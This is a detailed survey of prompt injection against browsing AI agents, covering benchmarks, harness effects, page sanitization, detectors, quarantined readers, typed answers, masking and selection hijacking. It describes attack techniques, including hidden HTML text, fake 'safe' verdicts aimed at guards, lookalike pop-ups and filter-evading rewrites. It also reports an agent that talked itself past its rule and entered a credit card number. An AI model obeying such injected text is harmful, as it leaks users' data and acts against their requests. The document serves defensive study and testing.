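In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark. It also reported that, in a separate behavioral audit, the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, a weakness that could help an attacker. Ten weeks later, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the card for the next version. A published rate describes only one version of a model, so a developer who upgrades has to test again.

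The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so someone who could spend a week probing Astra itself would probably do better than 8.5%.

### The same model in different software

A model browses only through a *harness*, the software that passes it the user's request, shows it pages and turns its decisions into clicks. The discussion so far has treated resistance as a property of the model alone. To measure how much the harness matters, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, ran seven models in six configurations of open-source browsing software. They used 158 tasks with injected instructions, 187 with deceptive page design, such as misleading pop-ups, and 160 in which the user's own request was harmful.

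They also paired each attack with a harmless version of the same interaction. If an agent completed neither, they excluded the case, because an agent that can't fill in a form will leave it blank whether or not it recognizes the attack. This removes the "security through incompetence" that made weak agents look safer than they were in WASP.

With GPT-4o as the model, the agent avoided the harmful action in 83.79% of the remaining cases when it ran in Agent-E and in 42.89% when it ran in Skyvern 2.0. Those figures include the harmful user requests, which aren't a web research problem. The attack success rates for the two kinds of hostile page, averaged over the seven models, separate the harnesses just as clearly:

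| Harness | Injected instructions | Deceptive page design |
|---|---:|---:|
| SeeAct | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 40.6% | 36.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Browser Use, text only | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The choice of model made much less difference to the injection results. Averaged over the six harnesses, the rates ranged from 27.8% for Qwen3-VL-30B, a fairly small open model, to 37.6% for GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 36.0%, but it was 8.0% without safeguards in Anthropic's browser test and 0.5% in the public competition. The three tests count different things, so none of them gives the model's "true" rate, and a developer can't use any of them to predict the rate in her own software.

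Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial systems with their standard models. Injected instructions succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Computer Use, running Haiku 4.5, and 14.3% against Gemini Computer Use, running Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The team then looked at where the agents stopped attacks. Skyvern 1.0 repeats the user's original goal to the model while it plans. When the team removed that reminder, the share of attacks reaching the planning stage that were stopped there fell from 71% to 54%. In Agent-E, one model summarizes the page and another plans the next steps, and the planner tended to treat an injected step in the summary as a legitimate order. Giving the planner the user's own words as well raised the share it stopped from 19% to 44%. Agent-E also passes on only the relevant parts of a page, but this made a difference of just six points in a test of 100 tasks, which could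 be chance.

A reminder in the prompt can also become less effective over repeated attempts. In one case, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. It had an explicit rule against providing sensitive information and at first refused. It then failed to detect that the form had been submitted and tried again several times. Over those retries, it treated the field first as unsafe, then as irrelevant, then as necessary, and finally entered the number. Research sessions are long and involve many retries, so this kind of failure needs more attention than a single-page test can provide.

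### What resistance costs in usefulness

The safest harness may not be the most useful. Skyvern 2.0 could do 85% of the tasks and avoided the harmful action in 58% of those, while Agent-E could do 61% and avoided it in 80%. Wu and colleagues treat capability and security as largely separate, and their experiments partly support this, although these figures suggest a trade-off. Reminding a planner of the user's goal should not make it worse at ordinary tasks, but they didn't report its effect on them.

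OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Both results are about users' requests, but a research agent can also fail by accepting a request and then discarding a harmless page because it contains instructions.

Harmless pages that quote injections are common in some fields. Tutorials and news stories about injections often include examples, and an agent surveying the literature on AI security would have to read them. A developer could measure the loss by giving the agent research questions whose answers are on such pages, then counting how many answers it misses.

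### Whether training can finish the job

OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for browser agents, and The Decoder reports that the company conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Beyond models' record so far, one reason to expect them to stay susceptible is that whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on more than its wording. "Download the driver before you continue" is helpful on the printer manufacturer's site and dangerous on an attacker's copy of it. A model has to infer what the user would want and who wrote the text, often from evidence the attacker controls. More training makes these inferences more accurate, but not certain.

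Some attacks contain no instruction for a model to recognize. Wu and colleagues included cases with no planted command or deceptive message, only an opportunity for harm, such as a credit card field in a form for choosing courses. These succeeded about as often as the explicit attacks. In SeeAct, the success rate on the injection tasks was 50.0% for these cases and 49.4% for the rest. From their reading of the logs, the team suggest that phrases like "ignore previous instruction" sometimes alert a model, whereas an ordinary-looking form field contains no such warning sign.

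The reply is that we should judge agents by how often they fail and how much harm each failure does, not by whether they resist every injection. OpenAI says it wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and people accept that even a competent colleague will occasionally fall for a phishing email. If one research task in 1,200 meets an injected page, the average rate for hundred-page tasks, and 1.4% of those injections work, an attacker succeeds in about one task in 86,000. That risk is well worth taking for someone who uses an agent to help her choose a laptop and gives it no access to her accounts.

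The reply is convincing to the extent that the stakes are limited, and the model's training does not limit them. Trail of Bits, a security company, explains in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that an injection alone can plant false information in a chat history without the user noticing. With the rest of the lethal trifecta in place, the same injection can steal private data. The user has far more to lose in the second case, even if the model is equally resistant in both.

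Agents also differ from human colleagues in that a text that works on one agent may work on thousands of others running the same model in the same harness, while a phishing email that deceives one employee may not deceive the next. The one-in-86,000 estimate assumes average pages and average attacks, so it no longer applies once an attacker gets such a text to rank higher in search results.

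## Can hostile text be removed before the agent reads the page?

Even the best models sometimes follow text they should ignore, so many developers try to filter it out with *sanitization*, which means removing or rewriting parts of a page before the agent reads it. Ordinary code can remove much of the text that visitors wouldn't see. Visible text is harder to filter because software has to judge from the wording whether a passage is meant to manipulate the agent.

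### Cleaning the page

The agent's software first fetches the page's code. It then *renders* the page, running the scripts and applying the styles as a browser would, because many pages load their text only after opening and styles control what a visitor can see. Next it drops the scripts, code comments and any elements the browser doesn't display, and extracts the remaining text. Finally, a detector or a second model can check that text for suspicious passages.

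Simpler tools skip rendering and keep all the text between the tags. In the made-up shop page below, which has a white background, the letters A to F mark places where an attacker could put an instruction.

```html
<h1>X14 laptop</h1>
<!-- A -->
<p style="display:none">B</p>
<p style="color:white">C</p>
<img src="x14.jpg" alt="D">
<p class="review">Great keyboard. E</p>
<footer>F</footer>
```

| Text | Can a visitor see it? | Plain text extraction | Rendering, then dropping undisplayed elements |
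|---|---|---|---|
| A, code comment | No | Removed | Removed |
| B, undisplayed paragraph | No | Kept | Removed |
| C, white on white | No | Kept | Kept |
| D, image description | No | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |
| E, review | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| F, footer | Yes | Kept | Kept |

Text B sits between ordinary paragraph tags, so plain extraction treats it like any other paragraph. Text C also remains after rendering, because the browser displays it. Software can compare the text's color with the color behind it, but this is harder when the background is a photograph. An attacker can also shrink the text or push it off the edge of the screen, and a filter needs a separate rule for each trick. Text D is meant for screen readers, which read it aloud to blind visitors, and some text converters include it.

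Removing hidden text needs no extra model, and it would remove most of the injections now on the web if the collection by Khodayari and colleagues is typical, since a visitor would miss about 87% of those. However, shops often put specifications in tabs that stay hidden until someone clicks, so a strict cleaner could also delete the list of ports that a laptop buyer needs.

A rule based on visibility won't remove texts E and F. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 injections, most of them from live websites. About 86% are in ordinary paragraphs, user posts, shared documents or messages. The share of injections that are visible on the web as a whole is probably lower, because the team moved or discarded any that didn't appear in a screenshot. But the collection shows that many real injections are visible. Unless software masks every region where strangers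 can post, it has to judge these passages by their content.

### Blocking the whole page

A classifier reads a page and gives it a score, and the agent's software blocks the page if the score is above a chosen threshold. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier from Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. They built 14,719 artificial pages modeled on what Perplexity's browser agent reads and trained the classifier on 11,039 of them. Both clean and hostile pages contained harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as the hidden form fields that sites use for security. Without these elements in the training data, classifiers just memorized words common in attacks.

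BrowseSafe splits a long page into chunks and blocks the whole page if any chunk looks hostile. The agent instead receives a notice that something was blocked. The notice doesn't describe the hostile text, because the agent might fall for it while trying to warn the user. Splitting pages into chunks gives long pages more chances to set off a false alarm, and research involves many long pages.

Chen and colleagues later trained a much smaller text classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so the classifier can't do well by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks.

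Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the National University of Singapore developed WARD, a guard that reads both the page's text and a screenshot. They also trained it to resist text aimed at the guard itself, such as a fake verdict that the page is safe. An earlier guard, WebAgentGuard-8B, caught 85% of hostile pages, but only 23% when the page's code contained fake verdicts. WARD still caught all the hostile pages that contained them.

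Each column below comes from the developers' own tests.

| | BrowseSafe | BrowseSafe-Guard | WARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training data | 11,039 artificial pages | 29,500 page pairs | 177,585 samples |
| Hostile pages caught | 84% | 98% as HTML, 94% as Markdown | 99.6% |
| False alarms | About 1.7% | 1.4% as HTML, 7.4% as Markdown | 0.20–0.35% of steps |
| Time per page | Under 1 second | 0.21 seconds as HTML, 0.08 as Markdown | 2.2–2.5 seconds |
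| Ordinary tasks lost | Not measured | 6.6 points | Under 0.4 points |

Zhang and colleagues say BrowseSafe's threshold produces 1% false alarms, but their scores imply about 1.7% on the test pages. Both BrowseSafe and WARD can run while the agent's model plans its next step, which took 3.6 to 12 seconds in WARD's tests, so the user may not notice a delay. However, the software must hold back the agent's next action until the check finishes.

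BrowseSafe-Guard did better on raw HTML than on Markdown, a simple text format that many agents read, although both contained the full injection. Converting a page to Markdown seems to remove clues that help the detector, so the detector should run on the original HTML even if the agent gets a cleaned version. Part of the gap may come from how the team inserted the injections, which could leave traces in the HTML that a real attacker wouldn't.

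The 6.6-point drop comes from an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It completed 97.85% of ordinary tasks without the guard and 91.21% with it, while the guard flagged 6.93% of clean pages. The agent lost roughly one task for each blocked page, probably because each task was built around a single page. A research agent can usually find a laptop's weight on another page, but it may have no substitute if the guard blocks the only forum thread about a failing hinge.

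WARD's losses are much smaller, but they were measured on WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop and a code-sharing site. A research agent opens a wider range of pages.

A separate detector can help even if the agent runs on a more capable model that could recognize an injection itself, because a model evidently misses things during a task that it notices when looking for them. Chen and colleagues had 15 models first classify pages and then, separately, carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it.

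### Cutting out the suspect passage

If one of forty laptop reviews on a page contains an injection, blocking the page also keeps the agent from reading the other thirty-nine. In *WebSentinel*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to locate the injected text so that the agent's software or the site's owner can remove it and keep the rest.

WebSentinel first pulls out the kinds of page content that attackers have used before, including forms, comments, pop-ups, emails and duplicated elements. Fixed rules find most of them, and a language model finds the pop-ups, whose code varies too much for rules. A second model then compares each piece of content with the surrounding page. It checks, for example, whether a form requests details the site has already collected, or whether a pop-up pressures the reader to do something unrelated to the page.

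Both steps use GPT-4o with detailed instructions, so the system needs no training data. It missed about 1% of 3,698 hostile pages and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 1,252 clean ones. When it flagged a page, it almost always picked out the right passage. Without the surrounding page as context, it missed half of the hostile pages in one test set and flagged more than half of the clean pages in another.

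Wang and colleagues cut the delay by removing menus, scripts and other irrelevant material before the comparison. Without this pruning, the system read 11 times as much text and took 6.3 times as long. The system can still be slow on a busy forum because the model has to check every comment and form. The clean forum and GitLab pages in the tests had 16 comments and 13 forms on average.

The error rates are low partly because of the choice of tests. The system looks for eight kinds of page element, which the team chose from the same five attacks that supplied the hostile pages. Its rules for comments match the code of particular sites, such as Reddit and GitLab. On an unfamiliar repair forum, the rules might not match a comment, and the second model would then never check it.

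### Rewriting the page without its instructions

DataFilter, the model presented in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), both finds and removes hostile instructions. It reads the user's request and the untrusted text, then reproduces the text without any instructions that don't belong. It uses the request because many instructions are harmless. For example, one email in AgentDojo is a to-do list, and deleting every command would leave nothing for the agent to read.

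They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of requests with accompanying text. Each example appeared once unchanged and three times with an instruction from another example inserted into it. The model learned to copy the clean text exactly and delete the inserted instruction.

The filter was not trained on web pages, but it also worked on agents. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of the strongest fixed attack from 42.5% to zero, and no attack in that test succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Averaged over three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from over 40% to about 2%, while usefulness fell by about one point. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks optimized by computer, and they acknowledge that the most sophisticated ones may get past the filter. Nasr and colleagues raised attack success rates above 90%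 against several defenses with similar scores, so the 2% is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop a determined attacker.

A filter that writes text can also invent it. An early version sometimes deleted an injection and then made up a continuation of the page. The team trained this out with examples that end abruptly, but even an occasional invented sentence is serious in research because it would appear to come from the source. Ordinary code could check that every sentence in the output also appears in the original. The worst the filter could then do is delete something important, such as the critical reviews.

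The filter also has to write out all the text it keeps, so the delay grows with the length of the page, whereas a classifier only has to output a verdict.

### Where detectors fail

A detector's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another. Wang and colleagues ran BrowseSafe while evaluating WebSentinel, and Cao and colleagues ran it while evaluating WARD. Both teams used attacks from the same four published studies. The table shows the share of hostile pages BrowseSafe caught.

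| Source of the attacks | In WebSentinel's tests | In WARD's tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| EIA, added form fields | 26% | 95% |
| Pop-up | 13% | 0% |
| VPI, pop-ups, emails and messages | 90% | 0% |
| WASP, comments and issues | 93% | 67% |

The teams probably prepared the pages differently before giving them to BrowseSafe. A developer who runs a published detector on the output of her own page cleaner is using yet another combination, so she can't assume any of these figures will hold.

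WAInjectBench, a benchmark for detectors on web agents, showed that some detectors catch attacks with explicit instructions but largely fail to catch those without them. Wang and colleagues tested two of its methods, which look only at screenshots. GPT-4o missed 85% of the EIA pages, where the attack is an extra form field that collects personal details, and a smaller model trained to detect attacks missed 77%. These tools are not built to find a slanted review that contains no instruction at all.

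Detectors are also less accurate when an attack is politely worded. Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity tested more than 20 detectors and found an average accuracy of 84.9% on explicit commands and 74.6% on attacks disguised as routine notices, where guessing would score 50%. Of the 11 attack types, detectors did worst on attacks that used languages other than English, at 76.0%. More training data may not fix this soon. In the BrowseSafe++ collection, English appears in 34,457 injections, Japanese in 85 and Hindi in 18.

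Screenshots show roughly what a person would see, so they should exclude most hidden text. But Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, cite attacks that use text too faint for people to notice and instructions that appear only when software shrinks the image. Their own attack uses a plainly visible, ordinary-looking pop-up that asks the visitor to sign in or prove that they are human. Its button leads to an attacker's page or starts a download, but the harmful address is in the page's code and never appears on the screen.

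They tested 360 such pages with agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also got a list of the page's buttons and links. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in about 90% of runs. With WARD, it still succeeded in 87% to 92%. When an attacking model could revise each pop-up up to ten times using feedback from the defense, the average success rate across all defenses was about 92%. For agents that also got the list, SnapGuard, a screenshot-based detector, had held the original pop-ups to a 16% success rate, but the revised ones succeeded 81% of the time.

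WARD receives the page's code, which contains the harmful address, but its developers first reduce that code to text and tag names. This makes the page easier to read, but it probably discards the address of every link, which may have been the only evidence of an attack.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their attack pages. After that, none of the attacks worked, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other agent. The hostile and harmless pop-ups look so similar that the detector could stop the hostile ones only by blocking many of the harmless ones. Checking where the button leads would help more here than improving how the detector reads the text.

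Attackers can also revise ordinary text to get past a filter. Chen and colleagues took injections from their collection and let an attacking system rewrite each one up to 64 times. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the originals, but the rewritten attacks succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the guard. The guard helped even less when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, which is the most relevant case for a research agent. There, it reduced the success rate from 98% to 91%. The guard slowed attackers down, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17.

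### Why almost every blocked page is harmless

Suppose a service's agents open a million pages, and one in 10,000 is hostile, about twelve times the average rate Khodayari and colleagues found. The agents check each page with a detector that catches 84% of hostile pages, as BrowseSafe did, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Hostile pages | Harmless pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 84 | 9,999 |
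| Allowed | 16 | 989,901 |

More than 99% of the 10,083 blocked pages are harmless. Catching all 100 hostile pages would barely change that share, because the false alarms come from the 999,900 harmless pages. In BrowseSafe's own test, about 98% of the flagged pages were hostile, but that was because half of all the test pages were hostile.

In practice, too, most of the pages a detector flags seem to be harmless. To build their collection, Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that a detector had flagged for a working browser agent, plus others that matched suspicious patterns. Three models voted on each page and confirmed 58,036 injections. Even if all of these came from the flagged pages, only about one flagged page in ten was hostile, although the models may have missed some.

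Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity recommend sending borderline pages to a slower reasoning model, which reduces the number of harmless pages blocked. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flags about 14% of clean pages when it reads them as HTML. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, using it to recheck the 10,083 blocked pages would leave about 1,430 harmless pages and 81 hostile ones blocked. But both models are likely to misjudge the same pages, so the real improvement would be smaller.

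Most of the hostile pages would have failed anyway. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the original injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. At those rates, the 84 blocked injections would have led to between 0.4 and 3.4 successful attacks. The service would therefore block between 3,000 and 24,000 harmless pages for each attack it prevents. That could be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account, but not for one that only reads and reports. The ratio would change if attackers used the rewritten injections, though the detector would also catch fewer of those.

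False alarms aren't spread evenly across topics either. Cao and colleagues observe that many earlier guards flag tutorials and support pages because these are full of instructions. An oversensitive detector can therefore block the pages a user needs to set up a printer. In Perplexity's tests, the detectors' average accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages without distractors to 81.2% on pages with three.

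Filtering harms research on AI security most, because sources in that field often quote injections. The agent could lose the papers with worked examples and keep the vendors' brochures, and its report would be less informative with no sign that anything was missing. DataFilter receives the user's request, which should help it tell a quoted example from a live attack, but it was trained on general requests and texts, not security papers. It is safer for the agent to list every blocked source in its report, so that the user can open the ones she needs.

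## Does it help to have an isolated model read the page?

A filter protects an agent only from hostile text that the filter recognizes. A developer can instead assume that some hostile text will get through, and have a separate model read the page. This *quarantined reader* has no tools, so even an injection that takes complete control of it can't make it order a laptop or search a mailbox. But the reader is useful only if it passes its answer on, and a hijacked reader gives whatever answer the attacker wants. The protection therefore depends on where the answer goes and what form it can take.

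### A planner that cannot see the page

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed hiding the reader's answers from the model that makes the decisions. That model, the planner, takes the user's request and chooses which tools to use, while a quarantined reader works on untrusted text. The controller between them is ordinary software, not a language model, and stores each piece of untrusted text as a numbered variable. The planner can pass a variable on by name but never sees its contents.

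Suppose the laptop buyer asks for an email summarizing the reviews of one model:

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the review page. The controller stores the page as VAR1 and reports only that it has arrived.
2. The planner requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the page to the reader and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The planner writes an email to the buyer with "VAR2" as its body.
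4. The controller replaces that name with the summary and sends the email.

If one review contains an instruction for AI assistants to search the user's mailbox, the reader model may try to follow it, but it can only write text. That text goes into VAR2, where the planner can't read it. The steps and the recipient come only from the user's request.

But the user does read VAR2. Willison notes that a hijacked summary could persuade her to paste a block of encoded data into an attacker's website. If the reader model had access to private data, the summary could also leak it through a link or an image, so the controller has to restrict both. He calls his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the planner would also undo the protection.

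For research, it's a bigger problem that the planner can't read untrusted text. It can have the reader pick the best laptop and can pass the name on unread, but it can't look for a third review when two disagree. CaMeL, a later design from Google DeepMind, adds rules about where each value may go, but its planner can't read untrusted text either.

### How an instruction survives a summary

A common shortcut is to have the reader summarize the page in ordinary prose and pass that summary directly to the main agent. Agent-E, the browsing harness whose planner tended to treat injected steps as legitimate orders, works roughly this way.

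Summarizing a page doesn't reliably remove the instructions in it. The reader may include an instruction in its summary because it is part of the page, or follow an instruction to copy a passage word for word. If the reader is hijacked, it may also write a new instruction in its own words, which the main agent may trust more than text taken directly from the page. Willison warned about this kind of chaining in 2023 and advised developers to treat everything the reader writes as dangerous.

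Injections do affect summaries. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) reports that instructions hidden in a page's code changed the summary 29% of the time with Llama 4 Scout and 16% of the time with the smaller Gemma 9B. Llama often repeated the injected instruction verbatim, which could pass the attack on to the next model.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes similar tests on security logs, where the attacker wanted the summary to hide a break-in. The most successful technique worked 96% of the time against simple defenses and 38% of the time when the model's output was constrained to a set form. The manipulated summaries usually left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They rarely declared the activity harmless, so a check for suspicious phrases would have missed nearly all of them.

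These tests end with the summary, as did those Khodayari and colleagues ran on models using the injections they had collected. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) measured what happens next, using email instead of web pages. Cheng and Tsao started with 649 attacks that had made a single agent, running on GPT-5 mini, send an unauthorized email. They then split the work between a reader that couldn't send email and an actor that saw only the reader's summary.

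| Arrangement | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent that first fills in a structured form | 92 | 14.2% |
| Reader and actor, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor, structured form | 0 | 0% |

The 0.31% is encouraging, but a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. The people who wrote these attacks were targeting a single agent, so they had no reason to write text that would survive a summary. The first row shows 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had already worked, and some of those might have failed on a second run. The structured form still had a field for ordinary prose, and injected content appeared in 63.7% of the summaries, which an attacker writing for the actor could exploit.

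*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attacker on an agent that fixes software bugs. The reader sees the bug report and sends hints of up to 100 characters to a second agent, which edits the code. A detector checks each hint on the way. The team optimized short hints to make the second agent write or delete a file, then planted text in the bug reports telling the reader to copy those hints.

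The reader copied the hints every time, but the second agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). When the team reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded again, so its success depended partly on chance.

With the hints, the system fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as an undefended agent, at roughly twice the cost. The system fixed none when the team allowed no communication. Longer hints made it more useful but easier to attack. On AgentDojo, with hints limited to 200 characters, average task completion was about the same as without the defense. But in the Slack tasks, the closest of the four settings to web research, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

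No published test appears to measure how often attacks get through free-text summaries in web research. The email and code studies suggest that a short summary stops most attacks, including some designed to get through it, but neither proves that it will stop every attack.

### Answers with a fixed form

Willison made one exception to his rule that the planner must not see the reader's output. If the reader has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases a defense on this exception. Its planner can receive whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and items from a list. The developer writes the list in advance, because an attacker who could add an option would use it to insert an instruction.

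A *typed answer* of this kind limits how much an attacker can tell the planner. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information:

| Form of answer | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One item from a list of eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Date within one year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| 100 characters, lower-case letters and spaces only | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 bits |

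The last row is the length of a Twin Agent hint, which is long enough to hold a complete instruction, whereas three bits are too few. A whole number without limits could in principle encode a paragraph, although the planner would have to decode it first, so setting a minimum and a maximum is safer.

The number of bits an attacker can send doesn't measure how much harm they can do. If the planner asks whether a laptop meets the user's needs, one false "yes" may decide the recommendation.

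Jacob and colleagues built three agents with typed answers and compared each with an ordinary version:

| Task | What the planner receives | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online shopping | Two numbers per review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | List of time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
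| Fixing software bugs | File number and line numbers | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

Scheduling works just as well because the planner needs only a time slot from the other person's email. A bug report explains what went wrong, and a file number with some line numbers can't replace that explanation, so the agent fixed less than a third as many bugs.

The shopping result is less encouraging for research than it looks, because it barely tests how much a reader loses by turning reviews into numbers. The agent succeeded if it bought a product with the attributes and price the user had asked for. The shopping environment had no reviews, so the team generated some with GPT-4o to hold the attack. An agent that ignored every review could probably have done just as well.

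### Masking the untrusted parts of a page

The planner in a typed system still has to navigate websites, where pages mix the site's own buttons and menus with text from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, by Kristina Nikolić, Egor Zverev and colleagues, describes a way to show the agent the buttons and menus without the strangers' text.

The software replaces each untrusted region with a placeholder before the agent sees the page. On the laptop's page, the agent would see the menus, the shop's own description and the "buy" button, but each review would appear only as a label such as "review:3". To learn about that review, the agent sends the quarantined reader the label, a question and the type of answer it wants. For example, it might ask for a yes-or-no answer to whether review 3 reports a broken hinge. The reader sees only that review, and writes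 down its reasoning and an answer. The software passes on only the answer, and only if it has the right type.

Jacob and colleagues had a developer decide in advance what the planner could learn. With masking, the agent makes up its own questions as it works, which suits research better. But it could ask for the first letter of a review, then the second, until it had spelled out the whole text, including the injection. The system therefore allows five questions per region and at most ten options in a list, so five list answers carry at most about 17 bits.

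The guarantee depends on an honest site owner. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the owner doesn't put hostile text in the parts of the page the agent can see, and in the main tests the owner also labels the untrusted regions. Labeling takes little work, since 15 to 30 rules per site covered everything on GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com.

### What masking costs

The team built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks needed only trusted parts of the page, such as filtering a shop's products by size. The other half needed untrusted content, such as the number of votes on a forum post. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks of each kind with masking as without it.

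The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times that of the undefended agent, depending on the model and the kind of task. Questions to the reader accounted for much of the increase. About 15% of the tasks cost less, probably because masking removed clutter and the agent used a site's filters instead of scrolling through long lists.

On a working copy of GitLab, the team used 41 task templates from the WebArena benchmark. The agents solved most of them, but models declared four impossible:

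- changing a website's title in its code
- finding the email address, or another detail, of the contributor with the most commits (saved changes) on a branch
- naming the person who had contributed most to a project
- naming its top three contributors

All four require text that strangers wrote. The team added a fallback that lets the reader return free text if the user approves it first. With this fallback, the agents did as well as undefended ones, but the guarantee then depends on the user spotting any hostile text she is asked to approve.

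Nikolić and colleagues measured masking's 0% attack success rate on a harder version of the WASP test, because the original attacks no longer worked against recent models. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the issue containing the injection, gave the issues more plausible titles, and had an attacking model revise failed injections. With masking, the agent still completed every ordinary task.

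The 0% figure covers only injected instructions. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later found that 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks got past masking when a worst-case attacker could choose the typed answers.

### Labeling sites automatically

Few site owners label their pages for agents, so the team also tried having a model label them. A model that read the page to find the untrusted parts would be exposed to any injections in them, so the software first removes all the text, leaving only the page's structure and the length of each passage. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then uses clues such as an element named "featured-review" to write rules for what to mask.

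The team compared those rules with labels made by hand. They counted kinds of element, such as usernames or comments, rather than individual elements. The first three columns are shares of the kinds that either the model or the people marked as untrusted, and the last column is calculated from those three.

| Site | Correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Wrongly left visible | Share of untrusted kinds left visible |
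|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Booking | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

On GitLab, the model missed about one in ten kinds of untrusted element, and masking provides its guarantee only if every label is right. When the team deliberately mislabeled only the issue description as trusted in the WASP test, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6% (plus or minus 5 points). That is close to the 8% rate for an agent with only a warning in its prompt. The rate for an undefended agent was 17%.

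### Choosing the wrong item

An attacker who can't send the planner an instruction may still control which item it picks. Nikolić and colleagues call this *selection hijacking*. They looked for cases by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could choose every typed answer on GitLab. Most of the cases it found would only make the agent fail at its task, but two were security problems.

In one attack, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to her "dotfiles" project as a guest. Project names are untrusted, so the agent sees only placeholders. It goes down the list and asks the reader about each one, "Is this project name dotfiles?" The attacker has planted a project near the top with a name that makes the reader answer yes. The agent stops at the first yes and invites Marko to the attacker's project. The attack works even though each answer has the right type and no instruction reaches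 the agent.

The other case works the same way with usernames. A user wants to add "stefan01" to a project, and the attacker has registered a longer username that also begins with "stefan", so it turns up in the same search. If the reader mistakes it for the right account, the agent gives the attacker access to the project. To do this, the attacker has to guess the user's task and the agent's search term, and fit a working injection into a username.

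The agent can defend itself by asking about every candidate before choosing. The genuine "dotfiles" project will then also get a yes, and two projects with the same name are a sign of tampering.

In research, the same check could help an agent find a manufacturer's official site among several lookalikes, if the official site is in the search results. It doesn't help with a question like which laptop has a comfortable keyboard, because the honest answer can be yes for several laptops.

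### Reading each source separately

The masking system gives each region to a new copy of the reader, which doesn't see the other regions. Suppose a page has forty laptop reviews and the agent wants a score from 1 to 10 for each. If one copy scored all forty, an injection in a single review could make it give every review a 10. With a separate copy for each review, the injection can affect only its own review's score.

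How the planner combines the scores also matters. Jacob and colleagues use the median, which is the middle score when all the scores are put in order. Suppose 25 reviews are unhappy and score 3, while 15 are happy and score 8. The median is 3, and adding one review with a score of 10 doesn't change it. But adding eleven such reviews would raise it to 8, although they would make up only 22% of the total. These reviews wouldn't need to contain an injection, since ordinary praise would be enough. Jacob and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the reviews, which keeps the median within the range of the honest scores. The median can still move within that range when honest reviewers disagree.

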